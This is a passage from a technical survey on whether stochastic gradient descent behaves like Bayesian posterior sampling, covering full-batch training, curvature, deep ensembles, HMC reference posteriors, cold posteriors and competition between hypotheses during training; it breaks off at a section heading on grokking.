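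Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, later showed that a larger network could do without the noise. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and computed every gradient on all 50,000 images:

| Training method | Steps | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same number of passes | 300 | 75.42% |
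| Full batch, longer training | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with a limit on gradient size | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and a higher learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| The same, with the penalty on smaller blocks | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Longer training and the limit on gradient size closed about nine tenths of the gap, so most of it came from difficulties with optimization. The penalty closed the rest. It changes the loss to

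$$L(w)+\frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\|\nabla L_j(w)\|^2,$$

where the data are divided into $m$ fixed blocks and $L_j$ is the loss on block $j$. Earlier theorists had derived this expression as an approximation to the average effect of taking SGD steps of finite size. It favors weights at which each block's gradient is small, even if the gradients of different blocks would cancel. In the earlier example of a single weight that couldn't fit both examples, the gradients at the best compromise were 0.3 and −0.3. The full gradient is zero there, but the penalty is not.

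These runs still used random alterations to the images. To remove this randomness, Geiping and colleagues altered each image ten times in advance and trained on that fixed set. Full-batch training then reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same set. Adding random noise to the full gradient worked much less well. One kind of noise raised the accuracy of the basic full-batch run from 75% to 79%, and another lowered it to 61%.

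Random exploration is therefore not necessary for good generalization in this setting. But the penalty imitates a bias that small batches create, so the experiment removes SGD's randomness without removing all of its bias. It also compares only the networks' accuracy, not the functions they compute.

### Full-batch descent can lower curvature by oscillating

Full-batch descent can also avoid high curvature without a penalty. On a quadratic loss with curvature $S$, each step at learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the displacement from the minimum by $1-\eta S$. If the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, this factor is below −1 and the weights overshoot by more each time. At a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is 200. The oscillation dies out at a curvature of 190, where the factor is −0.9, but grows at 210, where it is −1.1.

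In neural networks, the highest curvature often rises to this threshold, but training doesn't fall apart. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain why by expanding the gradient one order further than usual. Let $\bar w$ be the average position, $u$ the direction of highest curvature and $x$ the displacement along it. Then

$$\nabla L(\bar w+xu)\approx\nabla L(\bar w)+xS(\bar w)u+\tfrac12x^2\nabla S(\bar w).$$

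The oscillation swings equally to both sides, so the middle term averages to zero. The last term doesn't, because $x^2$ is positive on both sides. If $\sigma^2$ is the average of $x^2$, the weights follow on average

$$-\eta\left[\nabla L(w)+\tfrac12\sigma^2\nabla S(w)\right].$$

The oscillation therefore acts as a penalty on curvature. When the curvature passes the threshold, the oscillation grows and pushes the curvature down, which makes the oscillation shrink again. To find the average strength of the penalty, Cohen and colleagues required it to cancel exactly the tendency of the curvature to rise:

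$$\sigma^2=\frac{2\langle\nabla S,-\nabla L\rangle}{\|\nabla S\|^2}.$$

An equation for the average path of the weights was tested on a small image Transformer trained with a learning rate of 0.01. The curvature reached 200 after about 2,900 steps and then stayed near that value. The equation closely followed the actual average path, while the usual approximation, which assumes infinitely small steps, drifted away from it.

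The effect also appears in the two-weight network with target $ab=1$. At a learning rate of 0.5, the threshold is 4 and the curvature at the solution $(2,0.5)$ is 4.25, so a run that starts close to this solution overshoots by more and more. Each error shrinks $a^2-b^2$, as in the equation for label noise, and the run can settle only where the curvature is below 4. At a learning rate of 0.02, the threshold is 100 and the run stays near $(2,0.5)$.

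Observing a preference for low curvature is therefore not enough to show that SGD samples regions by their volume, since a process with no random steps can produce the same preference. The noise theories from earlier sections that treat SGD as a continuous random process also miss the oscillations, because they reduce to infinitely small steps when the noise disappears. Cohen and colleagues leave a corresponding theory for small batches as an open problem.

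### Flat regions don't always generalize

A common argument is that SGD generalizes because it finds flat regions, and flat regions generalize. In *Flatland*, Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026) tested this last claim by making flatness as extreme as possible. Their method automatically chooses very large learning rates while still guaranteeing that the gradient converges to zero. They used it for full-batch descent on 5,000 images from each of several data sets.

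Sharpness here means the loss's curvature in the direction where it curves most. Galli and colleagues prove that for squared error averaged over $K$ classes, sharpness can't fall below $2/K$, or 0.2 with ten classes. This limit comes from the adjustable number, called a bias, that most networks add to each output. Changing a bias moves its output by the same amount whatever the other weights are, and this alone contributes a curvature of $2/K$.

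Some runs reached the minimum within 100 steps and got stuck there, with accuracy no better than random guessing. The gradients in the inner layers had almost vanished, so training changed little except the final biases. Some curvatures were negative, so these points were saddles, not minima. When the researchers capped the learning rate below $K$, the runs passed through slightly sharper regions instead. Previously unsuccessful runs then reached low training loss and much better test accuracy.

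The experiment refutes the claim that flatter solutions always generalize better. It is weaker evidence against the claim that flatter solutions generalize better among networks with equally low training loss, because the stuck networks hadn't fitted their data. Galli and colleagues acknowledge this and say that larger experiments are needed. The correlation that Zhang and colleagues found among networks that fit their training data perfectly could still hold.

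Sharpness also can't directly explain differences in generalization, because it can change while the function stays the same. In the two-weight network, $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$ compute the same function and so generalize equally well, but their sharpness is 2 and about 100.

Sharpness, the highest curvature at a minimum, does not determine the volume near it, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the product of all the curvatures. Suppose one minimum has curvatures of 100 and 1, and another has curvatures of 50 and 10. The second is less sharp, but the first has about 2.2 times the volume. An optimizer that lowers only the highest curvature can therefore end in a region with less posterior mass.

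### Language models and data seen only once

Most of the experiments above repeat the same training examples many times. Language models often see each passage only once or a few times, which changes the role of gradient noise. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, compared the two situations using image classifiers and GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights.

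When training reused the same data, larger batches did better at first but ended with worse performance on new data, so noise helped in the long run, as the older studies had suggested. When nearly every example was new, larger batches did better at every number of steps. Small batches could still save computation because each step requires less of it, but there was no sign that the noise led to better solutions.

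Noise might still have led the runs to different solutions. To test this, Vyas and colleagues trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64 for 2,880 steps, 60% of the run, and then switched to batches of 512. The loss fell sharply, then followed nearly the same curve as a run with large batches throughout, shifted in time. They call this shared curve the "golden path".

They then compared predictions and found that, after the switch, the model differed from a large-batch model with the same loss by almost exactly as much as two independent large-batch models differed from each other. An image classifier gave the same result. The experiment shows that extra gradient noise early in the run left no detectable additional difference once the noise was reduced. The independent runs still ended at different functions, so the golden path isn't a single function that every run reaches.

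Later work on language models fits this account. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) reports a run in which the batch size increased during training. Its final loss was slightly lower (by 0.0053) than with small batches throughout, and it took 43% fewer steps. Using large batches from the beginning saved 75% of the steps but gave the worst final loss. So larger batches can remove much of the gradient noise later in training without harm, provided the run has taken enough steps early on.

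*Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) found that SGD is competitive even without momentum if the batches are very small. The researchers suggest that language model training stays far from convergence, where the gradient is still large compared with its noise. If so, theories of how SGD moves around a minimum describe a stage that language model training may never reach.

Claims about zero training error carry over least well to language models. If a phrase is followed by "tea" 60% of the time and "coffee" 40% of the time, no model given only the phrase can have an average loss below about 0.67. Its gradients on individual examples don't vanish even at the best weights, so the result that SGD stops moving at a perfect fit doesn't apply. The all-or-nothing posterior used in the million-run comparison and in Guess and Check doesn't apply either, because no weight setting predicts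 every word correctly. A posterior based on log-probabilities still makes sense, although it changes with each new batch in a single pass through the data.

Text whose next token is uncertain resembles data with conflicting labels, which can cause a slow drift toward lower curvature. A language model whose training stops far from convergence might show little of this drift. Repeating a limited supply of text would make training more like the older image experiments, in which gradient noise affected the final solution.

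Kwok and colleagues made small changes to networks' weights and found that pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones. Several fine-tuning runs from one model may therefore cover much less of weight space than several runs from scratch. But stability varied greatly between tasks, and in some cases additional pre-training made language models less stable.

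## Comparison with predictions averaged over many networks

Even if SGD sampled exactly from the posterior, the network it produced would have a higher expected loss than the Bayesian model average, unless all networks in the posterior made the same predictions.

### What an average gains over a single draw

The log loss of a prediction is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that a network gives to the correct answer. The graph of $-\ln p$ is convex, which means that a straight line between any two of its points lies above the curve. Jensen's inequality extends this to any number of points. If networks $1,\dots,M$ give the correct answer probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_M$, and the weights $a_1,\dots,a_M$ are positive and sum to 1, then

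$$-\ln\Big(\sum_m a_m p_m\Big)\;\le\;\sum_m a_m\,(-\ln p_m).$$

The left side is the log loss of the averaged prediction, and the right side is the average log loss of the networks. They are equal only if every network assigns the same probability to the correct answer.

Suppose two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the correct answer. Their log losses are 0.105 and 2.303, which average 1.204. Averaging their predictions instead gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5, for a log loss of 0.693. The first network alone would have done better, but nobody knows in advance which network will be right.

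The gain from averaging shrinks quickly as the networks agree more. With probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, averaging lowers the loss by 0.005, compared with 0.511 in the first example. The disagreement is an eighth as large, but the gain is about a hundredth as large, because small gains are roughly proportional to the square of the disagreement.

When the averaging weights are posterior probabilities, the right side of the inequality is the expected loss of one posterior sample. However accurate the sampling, that expected loss can't be lower than the loss of the averaged prediction. But the inequality also holds for networks unrelated to any posterior, so an ensemble having a lower loss than its members do on average isn't evidence that the ensemble approximates the Bayesian average.

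### Averaging near one solution

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA), the method that requires the least compute, averages weights instead of predictions. After ordinary training, the run continues with a learning rate high enough to keep the weights moving. At regular intervals, the algorithm adds the current weights to a running mean, which the final network uses as its weights.

In the river-valley picture of the loss, if two checkpoints lie 0.1 from the valley floor on opposite sides, and the curvature across the valley is 100, each has an extra loss of 0.5. Averaging their weights gives a point on the floor, with no extra loss. SWA therefore has much the same effect as lowering the learning rate.

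Averaging weights approximates averaging predictions only where the predictions change almost linearly with the weights. In the two-weight network $abx$, the weights $(a,b)=(2,0.5)$ and $(0.5,2)$ both predict 1 from an input of 1, so their average prediction is also 1. But their average weights, $(1.25,1.25)$, predict about 1.56. SWA therefore approximates averaged predictions for nearby points from one run but can fail to do so for distant solutions.

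SWAG (SWA-Gaussian) tracks the variance of each weight along the path as well as its mean, and stores some recent deviations from the mean to capture correlations between weights. It uses these to define a Gaussian distribution, draws perhaps 20 networks from it, and averages their predictions.

The Gaussian describes the movement of SGD, so it differs from the posterior in the same way SGD does. Fort and colleagues also found that networks drawn from such Gaussians give similar predictions, so averaging them helps little.

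Chaudhari, Choromanska and colleagues (2016), in *Entropy-SGD*, use the neighbourhood of a solution to decide where training should go. In place of the loss $L(w)$, they maximize the local entropy

$$F(w,\gamma)=\ln\int \exp\Big(-L(w')-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|w-w'\|^2\Big)\,dw'.$$

The integral adds up the low-loss weights around $w$, and the second term makes distant ones count less. A larger $\gamma$ narrows the neighbourhood.

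Suppose a one-weight model has two well-separated minima, with curvatures of 99 and 3. With $\gamma=1$, the wider minimum has the higher local entropy unless its loss exceeds the other's by more than 1.61. With $\gamma=1000$, this threshold falls to 0.046 because the neighbourhood is much narrower. Ordinary smoothing, which averages the loss itself, can create a false minimum between two sharp valleys.

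Differentiating the logarithm gives

$$-\nabla F=\gamma\,\big(w-\langle w'\rangle\big),$$

where $\langle w'\rangle$ is the average position under the distribution inside the integral. Each step of the algorithm therefore has two parts:

1. Start a copy of the network at the current weights and take 5 to 20 Langevin steps, with a pull back toward the starting point. Keep a running average $\mu$ of the copy's positions that favours the later ones.
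2. Move the real weights a short distance toward $\mu$.

The copy spends more time in wide valleys, so the real weights drift toward them. Chaudhari and colleagues report that small image and text networks reach test errors comparable to those of standard methods, and that the recurrent ones train about twice as fast.

Local entropy resembles the posterior mass of a neighbourhood, but at a much higher temperature. With 50,000 examples, raising the average loss by 0.001 divides the posterior density by $e^{50}$, while in the local entropy formula it lowers a point's contribution by only 0.1%. Entropy-SGD uses volume to choose a region, but it returns a single network, so it doesn't gain from averaging predictions.

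### Averaging over separate runs

Deep ensembles, which average the predictions of separately trained networks, include more disagreement than averages over one run.

Wilson and Izmailov argue that averaging predictions over many networks is a form of Bayesian model averaging. They point out that the aim is to calculate an integral over predictions, which doesn't require faithful samples from the posterior. Suppose two basins have equal posterior mass, and networks in one predict 0.9 while networks in the other predict 0.1. The Bayesian average is 0.5. Averaging a hundred samples from the first basin gives 0.9, but averaging one network from each basin gives 0.5.

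One test of the argument used a one-dimensional regression problem, where 200 long sampling runs gave a nearly exact Bayesian prediction. An ensemble of 50 networks came closer to that prediction than mean-field variational inference, which fits an independent Gaussian to each weight. The variational predictions were far too confident in the gaps between clusters of data. Adding networks to the ensemble reduced its error, while drawing more samples from the variational fit barely helped.

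MultiSWAG combines the two kinds of average. It fits a SWAG Gaussian to each of several runs, draws 20 networks from each Gaussian and averages all their predictions. Training takes as long as for a deep ensemble, but each prediction takes 20 times as much computation. On blurred CIFAR-10 images, MultiSWAG had a lower log loss than deep ensembles. Its advantage was clearest when the blur was strong. With mild blur, it helped most when there were few runs.

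A deep ensemble gives every run equal weight, whatever the posterior mass of its basin. In the earlier one-weight example, function A had two thirds of the posterior probability, but gradient descent reached it in only 40% of runs. If A predicts 0.9 and B predicts 0.1, the Bayesian average is 0.63, while a very large ensemble predicts 0.42. Adding more runs won't remove this difference. Wilson and Izmailov are right that the networks needn't be posterior samples, but networks drawn from another distribution need different weights to give the same Bayesian average.

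Sommer and Rügamer (2026) add in *Position* that a deep ensemble ignores the uncertainty around each solution, and that adding networks soon stops improving its performance. They accept ensembles as valid posterior approximations only in special cases, such as linear models that start from the prior and fit noiseless data.

### Averaging as uncertainty about one hypothesis

Ensembles can also succeed for a reason that doesn't apply to Bayesian averaging. *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (Minka, 2002) describes the method as "soft model selection". Bayesian averaging assumes that exactly one hypothesis generated all the data, and it weights each hypothesis by the probability that it is the one. As data accumulate, the weight moves to the most probable hypothesis.

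In Minka's example, each of three overlapping circles is a hypothesis that labels the points inside it "o". The correct label is "o" for points inside at least two circles and "x" for all others, so an equal vote of the three hypotheses is always right. But one circle matches the labels slightly better than the others, so as the training set grows, the Bayesian average gradually puts all its weight on that circle and becomes less accurate.

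With enough examples, even a tiny difference in error rate makes the posterior strongly favor the better hypothesis. Suppose two hypotheses have error rates of 20% and 19.99%, and the likelihood gives each label a probability of 0.8 if the hypothesis predicts it correctly and 0.2 if not. Each extra error then divides a hypothesis's posterior odds by 4. The worse hypothesis makes one more error per 10,000 examples on average, so after 100,000 examples it has made about ten more, and the odds against it are about a million to one.

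Minka's remedy is to apply Bayesian averaging to a larger set of hypotheses that includes combinations of the original ones. In the circle example, the posterior probability would then shift to the equal vote. A large neural network may already be able to represent such a vote with a single setting of its weights. If so, a posterior that concentrates on one function could still keep the benefit of combining several rules.

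Wilson and Izmailov use Minka's distinction to defend deep ensembles. The members all have the same architecture, so retraining them on more and more data should make them converge on one explanation, as the posterior does. This requires data that can distinguish the explanations. If two functions give the same probabilities on all the training data, as the counting and nesting rules for brackets did, their posterior odds stay equal to their prior odds.

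### The closest approach to the true average

Testing whether SGD or an ensemble approximates the Bayesian average requires a good estimate of that average. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, produced one for an image classifier with 20 layers, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). This method treats the weights as the position of a particle that slides without friction over the loss surface, with the prior included in the loss. To produce each new sample, it does the following:

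1. Give the particle a random momentum.
2. Simulate its motion in many small steps, each using the gradient on all the training data.
3. Accept or reject the end point with a probability that corrects for the error of the finite steps.

A long path leads to a sample very different from the last one. For a Gaussian of standard deviation $\alpha$, a path of length $\pi\alpha/2$ gives an independent sample. Izmailov and colleagues used this rule with $\alpha$ set to the standard deviation of the prior. Their prior variance of 1/5 gives a length of about 0.70, which takes 70,248 steps of size 0.00001.

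They ran three chains, or separate sampling runs, on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images, discarding the first 50 samples of each and keeping the next 240. The whole calculation needed over 60 million passes through the data, compared with 500 for one SGD run. Each sample took about an hour on 512 of Google's AI chips.

The table compares other methods' predictions with HMC's. Agreement is the share of test images for which a method's most probable class matches HMC's. Total variation is the distance between the two sets of predicted probabilities, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two.

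| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 | 70.9% |
| One SGD network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 | 71.0% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 | 77.0% |
| Langevin sampling | 89.3% | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.8% |
| Langevin with momentum and a cyclical learning rate | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 | 76.4% |
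| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.4% |

The deep ensemble was closer to HMC than the variational method was, and about as close as basic Langevin sampling. This supports Wilson and Izmailov's claim that ensembles approximate the Bayesian average better than some methods usually called Bayesian. By either measure, averaging 50 networks closed roughly two thirds of the gap between one SGD network and a separate HMC chain.

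The distance between one SGD network and HMC is weak evidence of whether SGD samples the posterior, because a single posterior sample would also differ from the HMC average. The ensemble of 50 SGD networks is a better test because averaging removes most of the variation between draws. If SGD's end points were distributed like this posterior, the ensemble should match HMC nearly as well as another HMC chain does, but its match is clearly worse. The ensemble's predictions are also more confident than HMC's, possibly because the learning rate is lowered at the end of training.

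A single HMC chain can also explore very different functions. Izmailov and colleagues found that, for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, the spread within each chain was nearly equal to the spread across all three. Some individual weights, however, stayed in different ranges in different chains. The posterior therefore seems to contain connected regions in which predictions vary widely, although single SGD runs explore much less of this variation.

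The reference is uncertain because no test can rule out that the chains missed a region containing most of the posterior mass. Izmailov and colleagues found no sign of this in the predictions.

### Why the better average did worse on corrupted images

HMC had the best accuracy on ordinary test images but the worst on images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. At high levels of corruption, even a single SGD network did better. On the corrupted images, the more advanced Langevin methods came closer to HMC than basic Langevin sampling did, and they were also less accurate.

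Arnstad, Storvik and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes*, explain, following earlier work, that if an input is zero in every training image, its weights have no effect on the fit and so keep their full prior variance in the posterior. Suppose a hidden unit has 100 such inputs, their weights have variance 1/5, and a corruption raises each input to 0.5. The unit then receives an extra random signal with a standard deviation of about 2.2, which differs from one posterior sample to the next.

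The training data give SGD no gradient for these weights either, but weight decay shrinks them toward zero, so a corrupted input has little effect. Without weight decay they would keep their starting values, as the difference between the two weights does in the linear model. SGD is therefore robust here because it departs from posterior sampling. Arnstad and colleagues instead use a prior that gives each weight a positive probability of being exactly zero, and find that the resulting networks can be more robust to noise in the inputs.

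### Cold posteriors

Another result casts doubt on whether the ordinary posterior is the right standard for SGD at all. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, sampled from posteriors of the form

$$p_T(w\mid D)\propto\big[p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\big]^{1/T}.$$

This posterior raises the prior to the same power as the likelihood, unlike the tempered posterior defined earlier. A temperature of $T=0.1$ counts every example ten times and divides the variance of a Gaussian prior by ten. At $T=1$, the averaged predictions were worse than those of a single SGD network on both images and movie reviews. Lowering the temperature below 0.1 greatly improved the image classifier, which still beat SGD at $T=0.0001$. The improvement at low temperatures is called the cold posterior effect.

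Wenzel and colleagues looked for the cause in the sampler, the likelihood and the prior. The sampler passed its accuracy checks. On small networks with data generated from the prior, it agreed with HMC and predicted best at $T=1$, as theory requires. Changing the batch size didn't remove the effect. The prior seemed a more likely cause, because a typical random network from it assigned nearly all images to the same few classes. But no choice of prior variance removed the effect.

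They also trained a network with SGD, switched to posterior sampling for 500 passes through the data, and then returned to SGD, which restored the network's original accuracy. This fits with Peleg and Hein's finding that further training improves networks found by random guessing. It suggests that SGD's advantage comes partly from where it settles within a region of weight space.

Izmailov and colleagues traced most of the effect to data augmentation, which randomly flips and shifts the training images. When they turned augmentation off in Wenzel and colleagues' code, the effect disappeared. With HMC on movie reviews, $T=1$ gave the best accuracy and log loss of the temperatures they tried. Augmentation gives the network more information about each image, but each image still counts only once in the likelihood. The posterior may therefore be too broad, which sharpening would partly correct.

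Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, propose that common priors imply far too many wrong labels. Benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 have very clean labels, so each label should have more weight than the model gives it. In regression with Gaussian noise, raising the likelihood to the power $1/T$ is exactly equivalent to multiplying the assumed noise variance by $T$, so a cold posterior is an ordinary posterior for a model with a smaller assumed noise variance. There is no exact equivalent for classification.

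Neither explanation covers every case. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) cites work in which the effect survived a more careful Bayesian treatment of augmentation. Its own experiments used no augmentation, yet mean-field variational inference still did much better at low temperatures. The effect was much weaker in ensembles whose members repel one another. Cooling may help the variational method because that method can overestimate the variance of predictions, which cooling reduces. Some of the effect therefore comes from the approximation rather than the posterior.

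Switching between four simple families of prior made little difference in those experiments, though Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that priors may still matter. In *Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Rajpal, Leimkuhler and Jiang (2025) sampled a small digit classifier with a Gaussian prior and with a horseshoe prior, which pulls most weights toward zero but allows a few to be large. The horseshoe prior raised accuracy from about 95% to 98% and more than halved the log loss.

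Cold posteriors make comparisons between SGD and Bayesian averages harder to interpret. Averaging over a posterior always improves on a typical draw from it, but a single SGD network can predict better than an average over the $T=1$ posterior because that posterior is too broad for the data. SGD could still resemble a sampler at a lower temperature, although its uneven noise may not match any single temperature.

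### Samplers that start from trained networks

Recent methods combine training and sampling. They train several networks in the usual way, start a sampler at each one, and average the predictions of all the samples. Starting from trained networks avoids a long search for good weights.

*Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) combines this approach with a sampler that keeps the weights moving at constant speed. It reports that the combination is up to ten times faster than methods based on the No-U-Turn Sampler (a form of HMC that sets its path length automatically), with equal or better predictions. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026) adapts the sampler to small batches, which makes it practical for larger networks.

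Sommer and Rügamer argue that sampling now takes about as long as the training that precedes it. In a small regression problem, a single chain started from one trained network predicted as well as a deep ensemble of 35. They also collected results for larger networks:

| Network | Weights sampled | Measure | Comparison method | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 million | Log loss | 0.30 (deep ensemble) | 0.26 |
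| Vision Transformer, ten-class photographs | 22 million | Log loss | 0.99 (deep ensemble) | 0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 73 million | Log loss | 0.56 (SWA) | 0.31 |
| Llama 3, a language model | 218 million of 8 billion | Loss on English text | 4.20 (SGD) | 4.40 |
| Llama 3 | 218 million of 8 billion | Detection of unfamiliar inputs (1 is perfect) | 0.80 (SGD) | 0.95 |

The image results suggest that a deep ensemble misses useful uncertainty around each solution. For the Vision Transformer, sampling raised the typical probability of the correct class (the geometric mean) from 37% to 46%, while accuracy stayed at 77%. Sampling made Llama 3 much better at recognizing unfamiliar inputs but slightly worse at predicting English text.

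These methods don't show that training finds basins in proportion to their posterior mass. If the samplers rarely cross between basins, the number of chains in each basin still depends on where training started them. In the one-weight example, 40% of the chains would start in A and stay there, so the average prediction would still be 0.42 instead of 0.63. Hitchcock and Hoogland accept this limitation and argue that researchers should aim for accurate local sampling instead. They found that samplers can recover useful information about the posterior near a solution in models with up to about 100 million weights, even without a guarantee of covering the rest.

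Sommer and Rügamer concede that nobody can guarantee convergence for large networks with a realistic amount of computation. Arnstad and colleagues consider samplers that are exact in the long run still too computationally demanding to be practical. Prediction is demanding too, because every new input has to be run through every sampled network. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that this can be up to 1,000 times as demanding as using one network, even with the work spread over ten processor cores. They propose compressing the samples into a smaller set, and for large language models they suggest sampling only a small part of the weights. They think sampling is most clearly useful when a language model has to choose among fixed answers, as in medical triage, and say the benefits for open-ended writing remain unclear.

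## Competition between hypotheses in a posterior and during training

Bayesian updating and training a single network can both start with many possibilities and end with a few, but they respond to evidence differently. The probabilities in a Bayesian posterior add up to one, so a region of weight space can gain probability only if other regions lose it. Training a single network has no such constraint, but its parts still compete because they all respond to the same prediction error. The parts that reduce the error first leave less of it for the others to learn from.

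### Fit against volume in a posterior

A region's share of the posterior depends on how well its best weights fit the data and on how much volume lies close to them. Watanabe's free energy formula combines the two. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, write it for a region $\alpha$ as

$$F_n(\alpha)\approx nL_\alpha+\lambda_\alpha\ln n+c_\alpha,$$

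where $n$ is the number of examples, $L_\alpha$ is the lowest average loss in the region, and $\lambda_\alpha$ is the local learning coefficient, which is smaller when more volume surrounds the best weights. The term $c_\alpha$ collects everything that stays constant or grows very slowly. The region's posterior probability is proportional to $e^{-F_n(\alpha)}$, so a lower free energy means a higher probability.

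Suppose a simple region has a loss of 0.10 and a $\lambda$ of 10, while a more accurate region has a loss of 0.09 and a $\lambda$ of 50. With equal constants, their free energies (leaving out the constants) are:

| Examples | Simple region | Accurate region |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,092 | 1,361 |
| 42,600 | 4,367 | 4,367 |
| 100,000 | 10,115 | 9,576 |

The simple region dominates until about 42,600 examples, after which the accurate region does. The penalty for a poor fit grows in proportion to $n$, while the penalty for complexity grows only with $\ln n$, so the region with the better fit always dominates given enough data.

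The probability of the accurate region is almost negligible for 42,000 examples, then rises from 1% to 99% over about 1,000 more. Near the crossing, every 110 further examples multiply the odds in its favor by about 2.7. If the difference between the two losses on a single example had a standard deviation of 0.1, chance would typically move the crossing about 2,300 examples earlier or later than the formula predicts.

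Chen and colleagues checked the prediction in a network small enough for exact calculation. It compresses six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, into two hidden numbers and reconstructs them. Each input corresponds to an arrow in a plane, and the important solutions are regular polygons with the arrow tips as corners. A pentagon represents five inputs and ignores the sixth, with a loss of 0.069 and a $\lambda$ of 7. A hexagon represents all six, with a loss of 0.048 and a $\lambda$ of 8.5. Including the sixth input fixes three more numbers (two coordinates and a bias), and each adds one half to $\lambda$. The formula predicts that the posterior concentrates on the pentagon when data are scarce and on the hexagon when they are plentiful, and sampling from the posterior confirmed this switch.

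### Growth that depends on a shared error

A simple model illustrates how competition during training differs from this. Suppose a network adds up the outputs of several hypotheses. Hypothesis $i$ contributes $c_i$ at full strength, and its actual strength is $a_i=w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is a trainable weight. With one training example and target $y$, the output and the remaining error, or residual, are

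$$f=\sum_i a_ic_i,\qquad r=y-f.$$

Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, moves each weight against the gradient of the loss $\tfrac12r^2$:

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt}=2w_i\,r\,c_i,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{da_i}{dt}=2w_i\frac{dw_i}{dt}=4a_i\,r\,c_i.$$

Each strength grows in proportion to its current size. Integrating gives

$$a_i(t)=a_i(0)\,e^{4c_iR(t)},\qquad R(t)=\int_0^t r(s)\,ds.$$

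This resembles Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood. The starting strength corresponds to the prior, and the exponential corresponds to the likelihood. Training and Bayes' theorem can give exactly the same weights. Suppose two hypotheses both contribute 1, the target is 1, and their starting strengths are 0.03 and 0.01. They grow by the same factor until their strengths sum to 1, and end at 0.75 and 0.25. Bayes' theorem also gives 0.75 and 0.25 if the prior odds are three to one and the data are equally likely under both hypotheses.

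The agreement fails when the hypotheses differ in how much they contribute. Suppose one contributes 1 and the other 0.5, with the target still 1. The outcome then depends on the scale of the starting strengths:

| Starting strength of each | Final strength of the first | Final strength of the second | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.854 | 0.292 | 2.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.951 | 0.098 | 9.8 |
| 0.0001 | 0.995 | 0.010 | 100 |

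Multiplying both priors by the same number would not change the Bayesian odds. But in the model, smaller starting strengths give the contributors longer to grow exponentially before their sum fits the target, so the stronger one pulls further ahead.

Further evidence also affects the posterior and the model differently. If each new example is twice as probable under one hypothesis as under another, ten independent examples multiply the Bayesian odds in its favor by 1,024. In the model, the residual is zero once the sum fits, so further examples that it also fits change nothing, regardless of which hypothesis supplied the fit.

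A correct hypothesis can therefore remain weak because another fitted the data first. Suppose a correct rule starts at 0.0001, a shortcut starts at 0.01, and both contribute 1 on familiar examples. Training ends with the correct rule at about 0.01 and the shortcut at 0.99. Now add an example with target 1 on which the shortcut contributes nothing. Under an all-or-nothing likelihood, this example reduces the shortcut's posterior probability to zero. But in the model, the correct rule first has to grow a hundredfold, and the shortcut then shrinks only in proportion to one over the training time, because the error driving its decline shrinks too.

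Real networks don't contain a list of complete hypotheses, each with its own strength. But their layers also multiply weights together, so some of their parts grow in this way.

### Sudden steps during training

During training, the loss often plateaus for a long time and then drops suddenly. When Chen and colleagues trained their six-input network with SGD, the estimated $\lambda$ jumped at each drop in the loss. The run moved from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones, in the same order that the posterior concentrates on them as data accumulate. Chen and colleagues propose the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis", which states that a Bayesian transition underlies each of these training transitions.

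A Bayesian transition happens as the number of examples grows, while a training transition happens as the number of steps grows, usually with the data fixed. The hypothesis therefore doesn't require the two to happen at the same point, or require every Bayesian transition to have a counterpart in training. When the data set is fixed, the posterior doesn't change during training, so it gives no reason for a run to pass through solutions that would have high posterior probability only with a smaller data set.

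Gradient dynamics can explain the steps without a posterior. In the simple model, a hypothesis that starts very small has almost no effect on the loss for a long time, and then grows quickly as its strength approaches one. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, describe the same steps in two-layer networks that start from small weights and follow gradient flow, which has no noise. Zhang, Saxe and Latham extend this kind of explanation to convolutional and attention-based networks. In their account, training moves from near one saddle point to near the next, and each stage needs more hidden units than the last.

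The order "simple first, complex later" is thus weak evidence that training follows a posterior. In the six-input network, the same polygons matter in both the posterior and training, but the results don't show that free energy causes a training run to move from one polygon to another.

### Grokking as a contest between two solutions

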